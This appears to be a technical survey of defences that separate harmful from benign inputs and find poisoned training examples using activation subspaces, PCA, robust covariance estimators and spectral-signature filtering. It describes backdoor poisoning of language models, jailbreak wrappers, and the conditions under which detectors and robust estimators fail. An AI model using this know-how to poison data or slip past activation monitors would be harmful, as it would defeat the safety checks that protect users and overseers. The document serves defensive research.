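# Separating harmful from benign representations in neural networks with subspace projection and robust statistics

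## Activations, projections and the separation problem

Researchers use subspace projection, a technique from linear algebra, to tell harmful inputs to a neural network from benign ones. The technique works on the network's activations, the long vectors it computes at each stage of processing an input, rather than on the wording of a prompt or the pixels of an image. A detector picks a few directions in the space of these vectors and measures how far each input's activation extends along them. Defenders also use robust statistics, the study of estimates that stay reliable when some of the data are corrupted, because the data they use to find the directions often contain some of the inputs the detector should catch.

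### From a prompt to a point

A language model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each token position carries a running vector up through a stack of layers. This running vector is the residual stream. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, write each layer as two additions to it:

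h → h + a → h + a + m

Here h is the residual stream at one token position as it enters the layer. The update a comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier positions. The update m comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on each position separately. These vectors all have the same number of entries and count as activations, so a detector can read any of them.

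In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) run each prompt through Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, and keep the final layer's vector at the last token. The vector's 4,096 entries serve as coordinates, so each prompt becomes a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. Lengths, angles and distances follow the same formulas there as in three dimensions.

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so a 200-token prompt produces 6,400 layer outputs, and it is not obvious which one to keep. The residual stream is the usual place to read activations, but it has not been shown to be the best. In *VLMGuard*, which describes a detector for models that take both images and text, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that detection improved from the early layers to the intermediate ones and then declined towards the top. The best reading point was the full layer output in Qwen and the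 attention output in LLaVA. Weng and colleagues compared 18 pairs of models before and after post-training, and in all 36 models they could decode harmfulness more readily from attention updates than from MLP updates. In experiments on chemistry-related prompts in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026), both kinds of update outperformed the residual stream by 7 to 12 per cent.

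Choosing which token positions to read raises a similar problem. Many detectors read only the last token, since attention lets that position draw on everything before it. Others pool, combining the vectors or scores of all positions. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work that informed detectors Google runs on its Gemini models. For long inputs, it favours taking the maximum over tokens, because an average dilutes a short harmful passage in a long harmless document. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) warns that without averaging, one token with an extremely high score can cause an entire text to be flagged. One of the Gemini designs compromises by averaging within a sliding window of ten tokens and then taking the highest average.

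The choice of how to read vectors from the network affects the resulting "harm direction" as well as accuracy. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) fitted directions for harmful intent in four chat models, using either last-token vectors or vectors that keep the largest value of each coordinate over all tokens. At the same layer, the two directions were about 73° apart, but each separated harmful from benign prompts well, even on the other kind of vector.

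### Projection, covariance and principal components

Let u be a vector of length one. The dot product u·h is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and it measures how far h extends along u. For several directions at once, let U be a matrix whose k columns have length one and are at right angles to each other. The set of all linear combinations of these columns is a subspace, and the projector onto it is P = UUᵀ. The projection Ph is the part of h inside the subspace, and the residual (I − P)h is the rest, where I is the identity matrix.

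Three dimensions are enough to see it work. Take h = (3, 0, 3) and a single direction u = (2/3, 2/3, 1/3).

- u·h = 2 + 0 + 1 = 3
- Ph = 3u = (2, 2, 1)
- (I − P)h = (3, 0, 3) − (2, 2, 1) = (1, −2, 2)

The two parts are perpendicular, and their squared lengths, 9 and 9, add up to the 18 of h. The point (3, −3, 0) is as long as h, but its dot product with u is 2 − 2 + 0 = 0. A detector that measures only length cannot tell the two points apart, but the projection onto u can, because it is 3 for h and 0 for the other point. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) found this contrast in real data. The activations of 5,000 clean training images and 500 poisoned ones overlapped substantially in length but showed a clear gap along one well-chosen direction.

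The residual depends on both the subspace and the input. Adding (1/3, −2/3, 2/3) to U as a second column makes the projection of h equal to h, so the residual is zero.

Where should the directions come from? One source is the variation in the data. For N activations with mean μ, the covariance matrix is

C = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ − μ)(hᵢ − μ)ᵀ

and uᵀCu is the variance of the data along u. The first principal component is the direction with the largest variance. Each later component has the largest variance among directions at right angles to all earlier ones. Finding them is principal component analysis (PCA). For activations with 4,096 entries C has nearly 17 million entries of its own, so programs usually skip it and apply singular value decomposition (SVD) to the centred data. Stack the vectors hᵢ − μ as the rows of a matrix H. SVD factors it as H = ASVᵀ, where A and V have orthonormal columns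 and S is a diagonal matrix of singular values in falling order. The columns of V are the principal components, and the variance along each is its singular value squared, divided by N. The first k columns of V can then serve as U.

That procedure doesn't use any information about harm, so the leading directions may reflect phrasing, instruction style or prompt length, as Fang and colleagues point out. A defender who has labeled activations can instead subtract the mean of the benign ones from the mean of the harmful ones. The difference Δ points from the benign group to the harmful one, and dividing Δ by its length gives a usable u.

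The projection and residual are computed the same way whether U contains the main directions of benign data or directions tied to harm, but they are interpreted differently. In the first case, a large residual means that the input differs from the main patterns in benign data, while in the second, a large projection suggests that the input is harmful.

### Four tasks and what the defender has

One task is to find poisoned examples in a training set. An attacker adds them to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger. Tran and colleagues worked with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images per class. They added 250 images from another class, each with a false label and a mark that served as the trigger. The trained network kept its normal accuracy of 92 to 93 per cent on clean images but misclassified roughly nine in ten images with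 the mark. The defender has a class label for every example but does not know which are poisoned. Tran and colleagues also assume an upper bound on the number of poisoned examples.

The simplest case is a harmful request, in which someone asks a model for something it should not provide. Studies of this case use all three kinds of data. Llorente-Saguer fits directions from 100 labelled harmful prompts and 100 labelled benign ones. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) uses only clean data, about 40,000 safe prompts. Fang and colleagues start from unlabelled traffic in which one prompt in 200 is malicious, but they still use 100 labelled examples to choose the layer, the number of directions and the cut-off.

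A jailbreak adds a wrapper, such as a role-play or an encoding, to a harmful request so that a model produces what it would normally refuse. Defenders have many labelled examples of known jailbreak types but none of types that have yet to be invented. The labels also need careful definition. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng et al., 2026) separates three properties: whether the underlying request is harmful, whether it has a wrapper, and whether the target model complies. A benign request can have a wrapper, and most wrapped attacks in the paper's experiments failed.

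Small adversarial perturbations are changes to an input, often too slight for a person to notice, that alter how a network responds to it. Making them requires no access to the training data, unlike planting a backdoor. Fang and colleagues describe attacks that use gradients, the derivatives of a model's output, to adjust an image step by step until it elicits unsafe text. The defender has clean inputs and can run such attacks on the model in-house to produce as many labelled examples as needed, but only of the attacks the defender thought to run.

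Where clean and harmful data arrive mixed, the standard description is the contamination model. Each activation comes from a benign distribution D with probability 1 − ε and from another distribution W with probability ε:

F = (1 − ε)D + εW

Tran and colleagues apply the mixture model to poisoned images, and Fang and colleagues apply it to live prompts. The mean of the mixture is the benign mean plus εΔ, where Δ is the gap between the group means. At ε = 0.005 the shift is only 0.5% of that gap, but the attacker may choose W and can therefore place a few points far enough away to move an ordinary mean or covariance by any amount. Robust estimators are useful here because their error stays bounded.

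The fraction ε can also be very small. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted a trigger that made them produce gibberish. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, while 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens. Methods that look for a visible distortion of the data's distribution would find this poison much harder to detect than in CIFAR-10, where it made up about 5 per cent of a class.

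### Measuring separation

A detector gives each input a score and flags it when the score passes a threshold. Four counts describe the result. The counts below come from *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026), which tests a defence that bypasses selected layers of a model. A harmful prompt counts as caught when the response is harmless or garbled, and a benign prompt counts as caught when the model no longer answers it normally.

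| | Caught | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompts | 78 (true positives) | 22 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Benign prompts | 6 (false positives) | 94 (true negatives) | 100 |

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful inputs caught, here 78/100 = 0.78. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign inputs caught by mistake, here 6/100 = 0.06. Lowering the score threshold raises both rates, so neither rate alone measures how well the score separates harmful from benign inputs.

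AUROC, the area under the curve of TPR against FPR, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random harmful input scores higher than a random benign one, with ties counting as one half. Suppose three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three benign prompts score 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. The harmful prompt scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means separation no better than chance.

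Values below 0.5 mean that the ranking is reversed. Some papers then flip the sign. For example, *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026), which tracks how uncertainty changes across layers, treats a decrease as the sign of harm in Llama and an increase as the sign of harm in Gemma. Flipping is legitimate when testing whether a signal exists, but a defender without labels would not know which direction indicates harm.

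An AUROC also applies only to the two groups being compared. Luo and colleagues scored prompts to Llama-3.1-8B with a detector based on attention patterns. It separated harmful from benign requests with an AUROC of 0.936 when the requests were unwrapped and 0.803 when they were wrapped. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 5 to 27 per cent with wrapping. Luo and colleagues then compared the 27 wrapped harmful requests that succeeded with the 73 that failed. The AUROC for this comparison was 0.220, which means the same score tended to rank successful attacks below failed ones.

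Most of the ROC curve is irrelevant to a filter in daily use, because nobody would run one at a threshold that blocks a third of ordinary users. A more useful measure is TPR at 1% FPR, the share of harmful inputs caught when the threshold is set so that 1% of benign inputs exceed it. Llorente-Saguer found that ShieldGemma, Google's 9-billion-parameter safety classifier, reached an AUROC of 0.94 but a TPR of only 0.30 at 1% FPR. The TPR estimate is imprecise, since 1% of the 750 benign test prompts is only seven or eight prompts, but the gap is too wide for that to explain. The number of false alarms at a given FPR also depends on how rare harmful inputs are.

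### Unusual inputs and harmful inputs

A defender with only clean data can build an anomaly detector, which measures how far an input lies from normal ones. Ganguly and colleagues argue that this is enough because attack prompts have to depart from natural language to exploit a model, so a good description of safe text will expose them, including new kinds. On OffensEval, a collection of offensive social-media posts, their detector flagged 2.0 per cent of safe prompts when set to catch 95 per cent of the offensive posts, compared with 75.2 per cent for the best competing system.

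The result is less decisive than it looks because the safe prompts came from collections of instructions and the offensive texts from social media, so a detector could do well by telling posts from instructions. Llorente-Saguer found a similar shortcut: final punctuation alone separated two standard sets of harmful and benign prompts with an AUROC above 0.99, and had to be removed before anything else could be studied. Ganguly and colleagues also include off-topic queries in the class to be detected, which partly removes the distinction between unusual and harmful inputs.

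An input's distance from normal prompts does not reliably show whether it is harmful. Fang and colleagues measured how far two sets of inputs lay from the normal benign prompts in their data. Harmless questions from MMMU, an academic benchmark, lay further away (0.97 on their measure of distance between distributions) than the malicious prompts did (0.74), so any threshold on that distance that caught the attacks would also have caught the MMMU questions. Kramár and colleagues note that requests for help with cyberattacks closely resemble the everyday requests of people who defend computer systems, so a harmful request can also be typical.

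Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give a reason to expect such failures. They trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect pictures of dogs by their distance from the training data in activation space. The AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance, because the training task did not require features that separate dogs from cats. In larger classifiers such features often did exist, but they were mixed with irrelevant ones. Keeping only the most useful principal components raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average. However, choosing them required examples of the out-of-distribution images, and the best components for one set of these images did worse on others.

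Llorente-Saguer found a similar pattern in language models, where the harm direction lay about 82° from the leading principal component of benign prompts. An angle near 90° is unremarkable, since two random directions in a thousand dimensions usually meet within a few degrees of it. The detection results matter more. At a 1% false positive rate, scoring prompts along the benign component caught under 5% of harmful ones, while scoring them along the difference of means caught 71%.

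A detector tied to harm typically errs by reacting to a request's topic and missing its purpose. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) gives the example of a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. Labels help only if they include such cases. The case for a harm subspace therefore depends on how much a defender must already know about harm to find directions that work better than plain distance from the benign data, and on whether those directions still work when an attacker has influenced the data.

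## Estimating a subspace from contaminated data

PCA chooses directions by variance, and variance depends on squared distances, so one distant point can outweigh many ordinary ones. Take 100 points on the x-axis with mean 0 and variance 1, and move one that sits at x = 0 up to y = 100. The mean of y is now 1, and the variance of y is

(99 × 1² + 99²) / 100 = 99

The first principal component therefore points along y, a direction in which 99 of the 100 points do not vary. A defender who mistakes this component for the main pattern in benign data will compute a residual of zero for the outlier and residuals of about 1 for ordinary points.

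In *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods*, Hubert, Rousseeuw and Van Aelst (2008) call this kind of effect masking, where the worst outliers pull a fitted model so far towards themselves that it fits them well. Groups of outliers can do this even when a detector scales distances by the covariance. If 20 of the 100 points are at (0, 100), the mean of y rises to 20 and its standard deviation to 40, so the outliers lie only two standard deviations from the mean, inside the usual cut-off of 2.7 for two-dimensional data. Moving them to y = 1,000 makes no difference, because the standard deviation grows at the same rate as their distance from the mean. In an industrial example from the same paper, ordinary distances for 677 metal television parts showed only a few isolated outliers, but distances from a robust estimate showed a large deviating group among parts 491 to 565.

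### The covariance of a mixture

Suppose benign activations have mean μ_b and covariance Σ_b, while harmful ones have mean μ_m and covariance Σ_m, with Δ = μ_m − μ_b. If a fraction ε of the data is harmful, the overall mean is μ = μ_b + εΔ. Relative to μ, the benign mean lies at −εΔ and the harmful mean at (1 − ε)Δ. Each group's spread around μ equals its own covariance plus the outer product of its offset with itself:

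- benign: Σ_b + ε²ΔΔᵀ
- harmful: Σ_m + (1 − ε)²ΔΔᵀ

Now weight these by 1 − ε and ε and add them. The coefficient of ΔΔᵀ is (1 − ε)ε² + ε(1 − ε)² = ε(1 − ε), which gives

C = (1 − ε)Σ_b + εΣ_m + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

The last term adds ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² to the variance along Δ and nothing in directions orthogonal to Δ. In the example with one outlier, it adds 0.01 × 0.99 × 100² = 99.

This term corrupts any estimate of the benign subspace by pulling the leading components towards Δ. It also reveals the contamination, because it points in the direction that separates the groups. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, use the same identity to show that outliers cannot move a mean far without noticeably increasing the variance. If a fraction ε of the points shifts the mean by δ, those points must lie δ/ε from the clean mean on average, and they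 add about δ²/ε to the variance. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.5, they lie 10 units away and add 5 to a variance that would be 1 in clean data.

PCA has more difficulty finding a group when it is rare. Suppose both groups have the same covariance, with variance 1 in the widest direction and almost none along Δ. For Δ to become the first component, the group means must be about 4.6 units apart at ε = 0.05 and about 14 apart at ε = 0.005. In a backdoor example from *Watch the Weights* (2025), plain PCA separated the prompts containing the trigger when there were 313 of them, but not when there were 10.

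### Discarding outliers or keeping them

A defender may want to remove the influence of outliers to describe benign activations, or to find the outliers to identify poisoned examples or attacks. Hubert and colleagues treat the two problems as essentially equivalent, since a robust fit exposes the outliers through their residuals, and removing the outliers makes an ordinary fit robust. They prefer to start with the robust fit because it is easier to find enough good points than to find every bad one.

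The simplest way to keep the outliers is to apply PCA to the contaminated data and take the first component as an estimate of Δ. Tran and colleagues did this with poisoned images. It fails when the benign variance in some other direction exceeds the total variance along Δ. Suppose benign activations have variance 100 along x and 1 along y, and 5% of the data are harmful and shifted by 20 along y. The shift adds 0.0475 × 400 = 19 to the variance along y, which brings it to only 20, so PCA picks x. Dividing each coordinate by its benign standard deviation changes the variances to 1 and 20, and PCA then picks y.

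This rescaling is called whitening, and it needs the benign covariance. If the defender uses the contaminated covariance instead, both variances become 1 and the signal vanishes. A robust covariance estimate is therefore useful even to someone who wants to keep the outliers. The backdoor defence SPECTRE uses one to whiten its data.

### Matching the corruption model to the task

Robust methods differ in what they assume an attacker can change. In the contamination model, which goes back to Peter Huber, the attacker adds points without seeing or altering the benign sample. This model suits unlabelled traffic because people who send malicious prompts don't control what other users send. Someone who poisons a training set, however, may know its contents. For such cases, Diakonikolas and Kane define a stronger adversary who inspects the whole sample and replaces up to a fraction ε of it with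 arbitrary points.

The pattern of contamination in the data matrix also matters. Suppose the rows of a matrix M are 1,000 activations with 4,096 entries each, and five of them come from harmful prompts. The network computes every entry of an activation from the prompt, so a harmful prompt shifts the whole vector. The contamination covers only 0.5% of the matrix (20,480 entries), but it fills five complete rows. Methods designed for scattered errors, such as faulty readings in a few coordinates, assume a different pattern.

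Adversarial perturbations require a different contamination model, because an attacker can make a small change to every input. No row is then clean, which violates the assumption behind methods that rely on a majority of clean rows.

### Convex programs for corrupted entries and rows

Principal component pursuit handles scattered errors. Candès, Li and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Principal Component Analysis?*, split M into a matrix L of low rank, whose rows lie in a small subspace, and a sparse matrix S, most of whose entries are zero. They solve

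minimise ‖L‖* + λ‖S‖₁ subject to L + S = M

The nuclear norm ‖L‖* is the sum of the singular values of L, and ‖S‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of S. They are convex substitutes for the rank of L and the number of non-zero entries in S, which are hard to minimise directly. Setting the weight λ to 1/√n, where n is the longer side of the matrix, works without tuning. An SVD of L then gives the subspace, and the non-zero entries of S mark the errors.

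For an n × n matrix, the program recovers L and S exactly, with probability at least 1 − c/n¹⁰ for some constant c, under three conditions:

- The singular vectors of L are spread out over many coordinates, a property called incoherence. A parameter μ measures it, with small values meaning well spread.
- The non-zero entries of S sit at random positions.
- The rank of L is at most a constant times n/(μ(log n)²), and S has at most a constant times n² non-zero entries.

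The errors can be any size. The theorem assumes that L has exactly low rank, which is not true of activations, but *Stable Principal Component Pursuit* (2010) extends the method to data that also contain small noise.

The method is unsuited to harmful prompts because it needs the errors to be in random positions. Candès and colleagues give an extreme case in which the errors fill one column and exactly cancel that column of L, so no method could recover it. The same holds for rows. They also point out that either L or S may be the part of interest. In surveillance video, L captures the still background and S captures the people moving in front of it.

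Xu, Caramanis and Sanghavi (2010), in *Robust PCA via Outlier Pursuit*, change the penalty to suit whole corrupted points. With activations as rows, the program is

minimise ‖L‖* + λ Σᵢ‖Cᵢ‖ subject to L + C = M

where Cᵢ is the i-th row of C and ‖Cᵢ‖ its length. Charging for the length of each row favours solutions in which most rows of C are exactly zero. The output is the subspace spanned by L and a list of the non-zero rows of C, so the defender gets both the benign directions and the suspected outliers. Rotating all the data does not affect the result, whereas principal component pursuit depends on the choice of coordinates.

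If the clean points lie exactly in an r-dimensional subspace, outlier pursuit recovers it whenever the corrupted fraction γ satisfies

γ/(1 − γ) ≤ 9/(121μr)

Here μ measures whether enough clean points support each direction of the subspace, and its best value is 1. At μ = 1, the guarantee covers up to 6.9% corruption for one dimension but only 0.74% for ten. With noisy data, the constant falls from 9/121 to 9/1024, and the limit for ten dimensions drops to 0.09%. In the traffic that Fang and colleagues studied, one prompt in 200 was malicious, which is between the two limits for ten dimensions. The method may still work there, since the theorem gives only a sufficient condition, but no method can guarantee recovery once γ reaches 1/(r + 1), or 9.1% for ten dimensions.

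The theorem's guarantee of identifying outliers is also limited to those outside the recovered subspace. If a harmful prompt's activation is a combination of the usual benign directions, C will not capture it, however harmful its content.

### The minimum covariance determinant and ROBPCA

Another way to get a robust estimate is to find a tight core of the data and fit only that. The minimum covariance determinant (MCD) is the best-known example. It searches for the s points, out of n, whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, which corresponds to the most compact cloud. Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw (2017), in *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions*, describe the standard algorithm. For data with p coordinates:

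1. Draw p + 1 points at random and compute their mean and covariance.
2. Measure every point's distance from that mean, scaled by that covariance, and keep the s nearest points.
3. Recompute the mean and covariance from those s points and return to step 2. The determinant never rises, so the process settles.
4. Repeat from many random starts and keep the result with the lowest determinant.
5. Drop the points whose distance exceeds a cut-off and compute a final mean and covariance from the rest.

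The breakdown value of an estimator is the smallest fraction of points that an attacker must replace to make it useless. One point is enough for the ordinary mean. The MCD's breakdown value is about 50% when s is half the data and about 25% when s is three quarters of it. Keeping fewer points makes the estimates less precise. On clean two-dimensional Gaussian data with s at half, the initial estimates of variance are only 6% as efficient as the ordinary ones, though step 5 raises this to 45.5%.

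The MCD needs far more data points (n) than dimensions (p). If the subset size s is no larger than p, every subset's covariance matrix has determinant zero, so the search cannot use the determinant to choose between subsets. The method requires n > 2p, and the paper recommends n > 5p. For activations with 4,096 entries, this means more than 8,192 prompts at minimum and preferably more than 20,480. A regularised version removes this requirement.

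ROBPCA gets round the problem by reducing the dimension first. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (2017) describes it as a hybrid of projection pursuit, which examines data one direction at a time, and robust covariance estimation. *RobPy* (2024), which presents a software package for robust statistics, lists three steps:

1. Give each point an outlyingness score and keep the s points with the lowest. The score is the point's distance from the median along a direction, divided by the typical distance along that direction, for whichever direction makes the ratio largest.
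2. Compute the covariance of those points and project all the data onto its k leading eigenvectors.
3. Apply the MCD to the k-dimensional data. The eigenvectors of the resulting covariance are the robust principal components.

With k = 10, the rule of five points per dimension requires only 50 points in step 3, but step 1 is still difficult. When there are about as many coordinates as points, almost every point has some direction that separates it from the rest, so ordinary points look extreme too. *Principal Component Analysis with Contaminated Data* (2010) shows that ordinary points can then have higher outlyingness than corrupted ones. Software also cannot try every direction, only a sample, and *Robust Orthogonal Complement Principal Component Analysis* (2014) reports that ROBPCA may fail in very simple cases for this reason.

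Spherical PCA is cruder but works better in many dimensions. It moves every point to distance 1 from a robust centre and then applies ordinary PCA. In the opening example, with the centre at the origin, the outlier moves from (0, 100) to (0, 1), and the ordinary points move to (1, 0) or (−1, 0). The variance is now about 0.99 along x and 0.01 along y, so the first component points along x again.

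### The spectral filter

A harm direction is often computed from the difference between two means, so estimating the means robustly matters as much as estimating the subspace robustly. In high dimensions, outliers can shift a mean even when none of them looks unusual on its own. Suppose benign activations are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in each of 4,096 coordinates, and an attacker places 5% of the data at +1 in every coordinate. These points lie √4096 = 64 from the centre, about as far as typical benign points, but together they move the mean by 0.05 × 64 = 3.2.

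Taking the median of each coordinate increases the error. Each median moves by only about 0.066, but the errors all point the same way and combine to 0.066 × 64 ≈ 4.2. The attack can be detected from the covariance, though, because the variance along the direction of the shift rises from 1 to about 195.

The spectral filter uses this trace. It originates in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016), and Diakonikolas and Kane present it in simplified form:

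1. Compute the mean and covariance of the current points.
2. Find the largest eigenvalue and its eigenvector v. If the eigenvalue is close to what clean data would give, return the mean and stop.
3. Otherwise project the points onto v and remove those that lie further out than the benign distribution allows.
4. Return to step 1 with the remaining points.

The filter also removes some benign points, but in the basic version at least two thirds of the points it removes are outliers. It does not need to find every outlier, because outliers in random directions largely cancel out. Only those in the same direction can shift the mean much.

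For Gaussian data with known covariance, the filter's error is at most a constant times ε√log(1/ε) in any dimension. The coordinatewise median and the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to the data) can both have errors of order ε√d, where d is the number of dimensions. At ε = 0.05 and d = 4,096, these expressions are 0.09 and 3.2, ignoring constants. No estimator can guarantee an error below order ε, even with unlimited data, because an attacker can contaminate two nearby benign distributions so that they produce the same mixture. The filter had the smallest error of all the methods in every simulation trial in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017).

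The filter requires the benign covariance to determine whether an eigenvalue is too large, and its guarantee requires on the order of d/ε² points, which is 1.6 million in this example. If the defender knows only an upper bound σ² on the variance in every direction, the best possible error rises to order σ√ε. Estimating a covariance robustly is harder than estimating a mean, because the standard approach treats the covariance as the mean of a vector with about d²/2 entries, more than eight million here.

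### Small changes to every point

Awasthi, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations*, study an attacker who may change every coordinate of every point by up to δ. They measure a projector P by κ, the maximum length of Pz when every entry of z is between −1 and 1, so the attacker can move a point's projection by at most κδ. For projection onto a single unit vector u, κ is the sum of the absolute values of u's entries. It is 1 if u lies along one coordinate and 64 if u has 4,096 entries of 1/64.

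They look for the subspace that leaves the smallest residuals while keeping κ below a chosen limit. Finding the exact optimum is computationally intractable, but their algorithm comes within constant factors of the best residual error and the best κ. It also tolerates perturbed training data, sometimes even when the total change to each point is larger than the point itself. For CIFAR-10 images, a 200-dimensional subspace captured over 99% of the signal with κ between 19 and 21, compared with a maximum of 32.

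This conflicts with principal component pursuit, which needs directions spread over many coordinates to distinguish structure from scattered errors. Those directions have a large κ, which makes them the most vulnerable to many small changes. The theory also bounds changes to PCA's input vectors. For images, these would be vectors of pixels, and an imperceptible change to the pixels can still change a deep network's activations greatly.

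Li, Lai and Cui (2019), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Subspace Learning*, calculate how far an attacker can turn the subspace that ordinary PCA finds. The attacker can change the data matrix by at most η, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its entries. In the simplest case, where the subspace spans all the data points and the change has rank one, the largest possible angle is arcsin(η/σ), where σ is the smallest singular value. A change half as large as σ can turn the subspace by up to 30°, and one larger than σ can turn it by 90°. Adding directions with small singular values to a subspace therefore makes it easier for an attacker to turn.

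### Robust estimators on language-model activations

Few researchers have tried these estimators on language models. Anderson and Phillips (2025), in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, tested them when the number of dimensions d was close to or greater than the number of points n, as is common with activations. The spectral filter broke down because its usual threshold is set for clean, whitened data whose largest eigenvalue is close to 1, but when d equals n that eigenvalue is close to 4. The filter therefore classifies clean data as contaminated and keeps deleting good points. Anderson and Phillips corrected the threshold by adding a term that depends on √(d/n). They made the same change to quantum entropy scoring, a related method that scores points along many high-variance directions at once.

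The table shows the average distance from the true mean on simulated, corrupted Gaussian data in 500 dimensions.

| Estimator | 500 points | 200 points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 2.47 | 2.74 |
| Spectral filter, original threshold | 13.49 | 17.06 |
| Spectral filter, corrected threshold | 1.07 | 1.69 |
| Quantum entropy scoring, original threshold | 20.81 | 20.88 |
| Quantum entropy scoring, corrected threshold | 1.04 | 1.70 |

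The corrected filter still failed badly on real activations. Anderson and Phillips collected the vectors that four small language models produce for the word "field" in 400 sentences about farmland, and replaced some of them with vectors from sentences about fields of study. The filter probably failed because the clean vectors varied much more in some directions than in others. Quantum entropy scoring almost matched the mean of the clean vectors, but only with a limit on how many points it could delete.

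In another of their simulations, the clean data formed three clusters, and several estimators got much worse as corruption increased, perhaps because they deleted a whole clean cluster. Real traffic also has benign minorities, such as prompts in a rare language, which a robust estimator may treat as outliers because it cannot identify them as harmless.

Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, applied robust means to three chat models. Steering adds a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour, and the vector is usually a difference of means, like Δ. They computed it from 800 pairs of answers, one with a trait such as power-seeking and one without, and corrupted up to 40% of the pairs.

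The effect depended on the type of corruption. Adding the same kind of random text to both groups, so that it makes up a fraction ε of each, shrinks the difference to about (1 − ε)Δ. Swapping the labels of a fraction ε of the pairs shrinks it to (1 − 2ε)Δ, so at 30% swapped labels the vector has 40% of its length but roughly the same direction. That weakens steering, but it should matter little to a detector that uses only the direction. If a fraction ε of the pairs are for another trait, with its own difference Δ′, the result is (1 − ε)Δ + εΔ′, which points in a different direction.

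Steering still mostly worked with the ordinary mean when up to 10 to 20% of the data was corrupted. Beyond that, an estimator by Lee and Valiant, which gives less weight to points far from an initial centre, removed much of the damage. Most other robust methods did barely better than the ordinary mean, and quantum entropy scoring often found no outliers. Making the data set ten times larger changed little, so a shortage of data was not the whole problem.

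The Lee–Valiant estimator was less reliable when the injected trait resembled the intended one. When power-seeking examples were mixed in with wealth-seeking ones, it sometimes treated the wealth-seeking examples as the outliers and moved the vector closer to power-seeking. A detector for one type of harm could have the same problem if its training examples include a closely related type.

The classical estimators are even rarer in work on neural networks. *A Distance-based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies the MCD to the features of reinforcement learning networks, with a separate estimate for each action. Safety detectors for language models mostly use ordinary means, covariances and SVD. For example, *SALLIE* (2026) describes a jailbreak detector that optionally applies plain PCA to pooled benign and malicious activations, and *AdaptiveGuard* (2025)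 uses ordinary class means and a shared covariance. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) lists several more detectors that measure covariance-scaled distances on raw activations.

Ordinary estimates are reasonable for carefully labelled prompts, because steering vectors still worked well under moderate corruption. They are riskier when a defender uses live traffic as the sample of normal behaviour, because many copies of one malicious prompt could mask each other, as the 20 points at (0, 100) did, even if the attacker didn't intend it.

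## Finding poisoned training examples from the covariance spectrum

A defender can find poisoned examples by the distortion they cause in a covariance matrix. Tran and colleagues called this distortion a spectral signature, after the matrix's spectrum, the list of its eigenvalues. An attacker who adds mislabelled images to a class creates two groups under one label. If the gap Δ between the groups' means adds enough variance, the first principal component turns towards Δ, and the poisoned images lie far out along that component.

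### The algorithm

The defender starts with a training set that may contain poison and an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples in a class.

1. Train the network on the whole training set, including any poison.
2. For each label, run that label's examples through the network and keep the activations h from one layer.
3. Subtract the class mean μ and find the top right singular vector v of the centred data.
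4. Give each example the score (v·(h − μ))².
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the assumed limit.
6. Retrain from a random start on the remaining examples.

Step 1 deliberately plants the backdoor because the method depends on the network having learned the trigger. The trigger alone predicts the attacker's label, so training strengthens its signal in the later layers. When Tran and colleagues scored raw pixels instead, the large variation among ordinary photographs hid the poison, even after they turned off the random flips and shifts that move the trigger around during training. The choice of direction also matters, since projecting the activations onto a random direction did not separate poisoned and clean examples well.

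The defender doesn't know which class the attacker chose, so step 5 removes images from every class. With a limit of 250 poisoned images and the ten classes of CIFAR-10, it removes 3,750 images, of which at least 3,500 are clean. The procedure never checks whether v is related to a trigger. In a clean class, v is the direction of greatest ordinary variation, and the removed images are unusual but harmless. The method is therefore an anomaly detector, and v is related to harm only when poisoned images dominate the variance.

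### How far apart the groups must be

Tran and colleagues prove a condition under which this works. Suppose that neither group has variance above σ² in any direction. If

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

then some threshold on |v·(h − μ)| separates the groups, in the sense that less than a fraction ε of the benign points lie above it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned points lie below it.

For ε = 0.05 and σ = 1, the squared gap must be at least 120, so the means must be at least about 10.95 apart.

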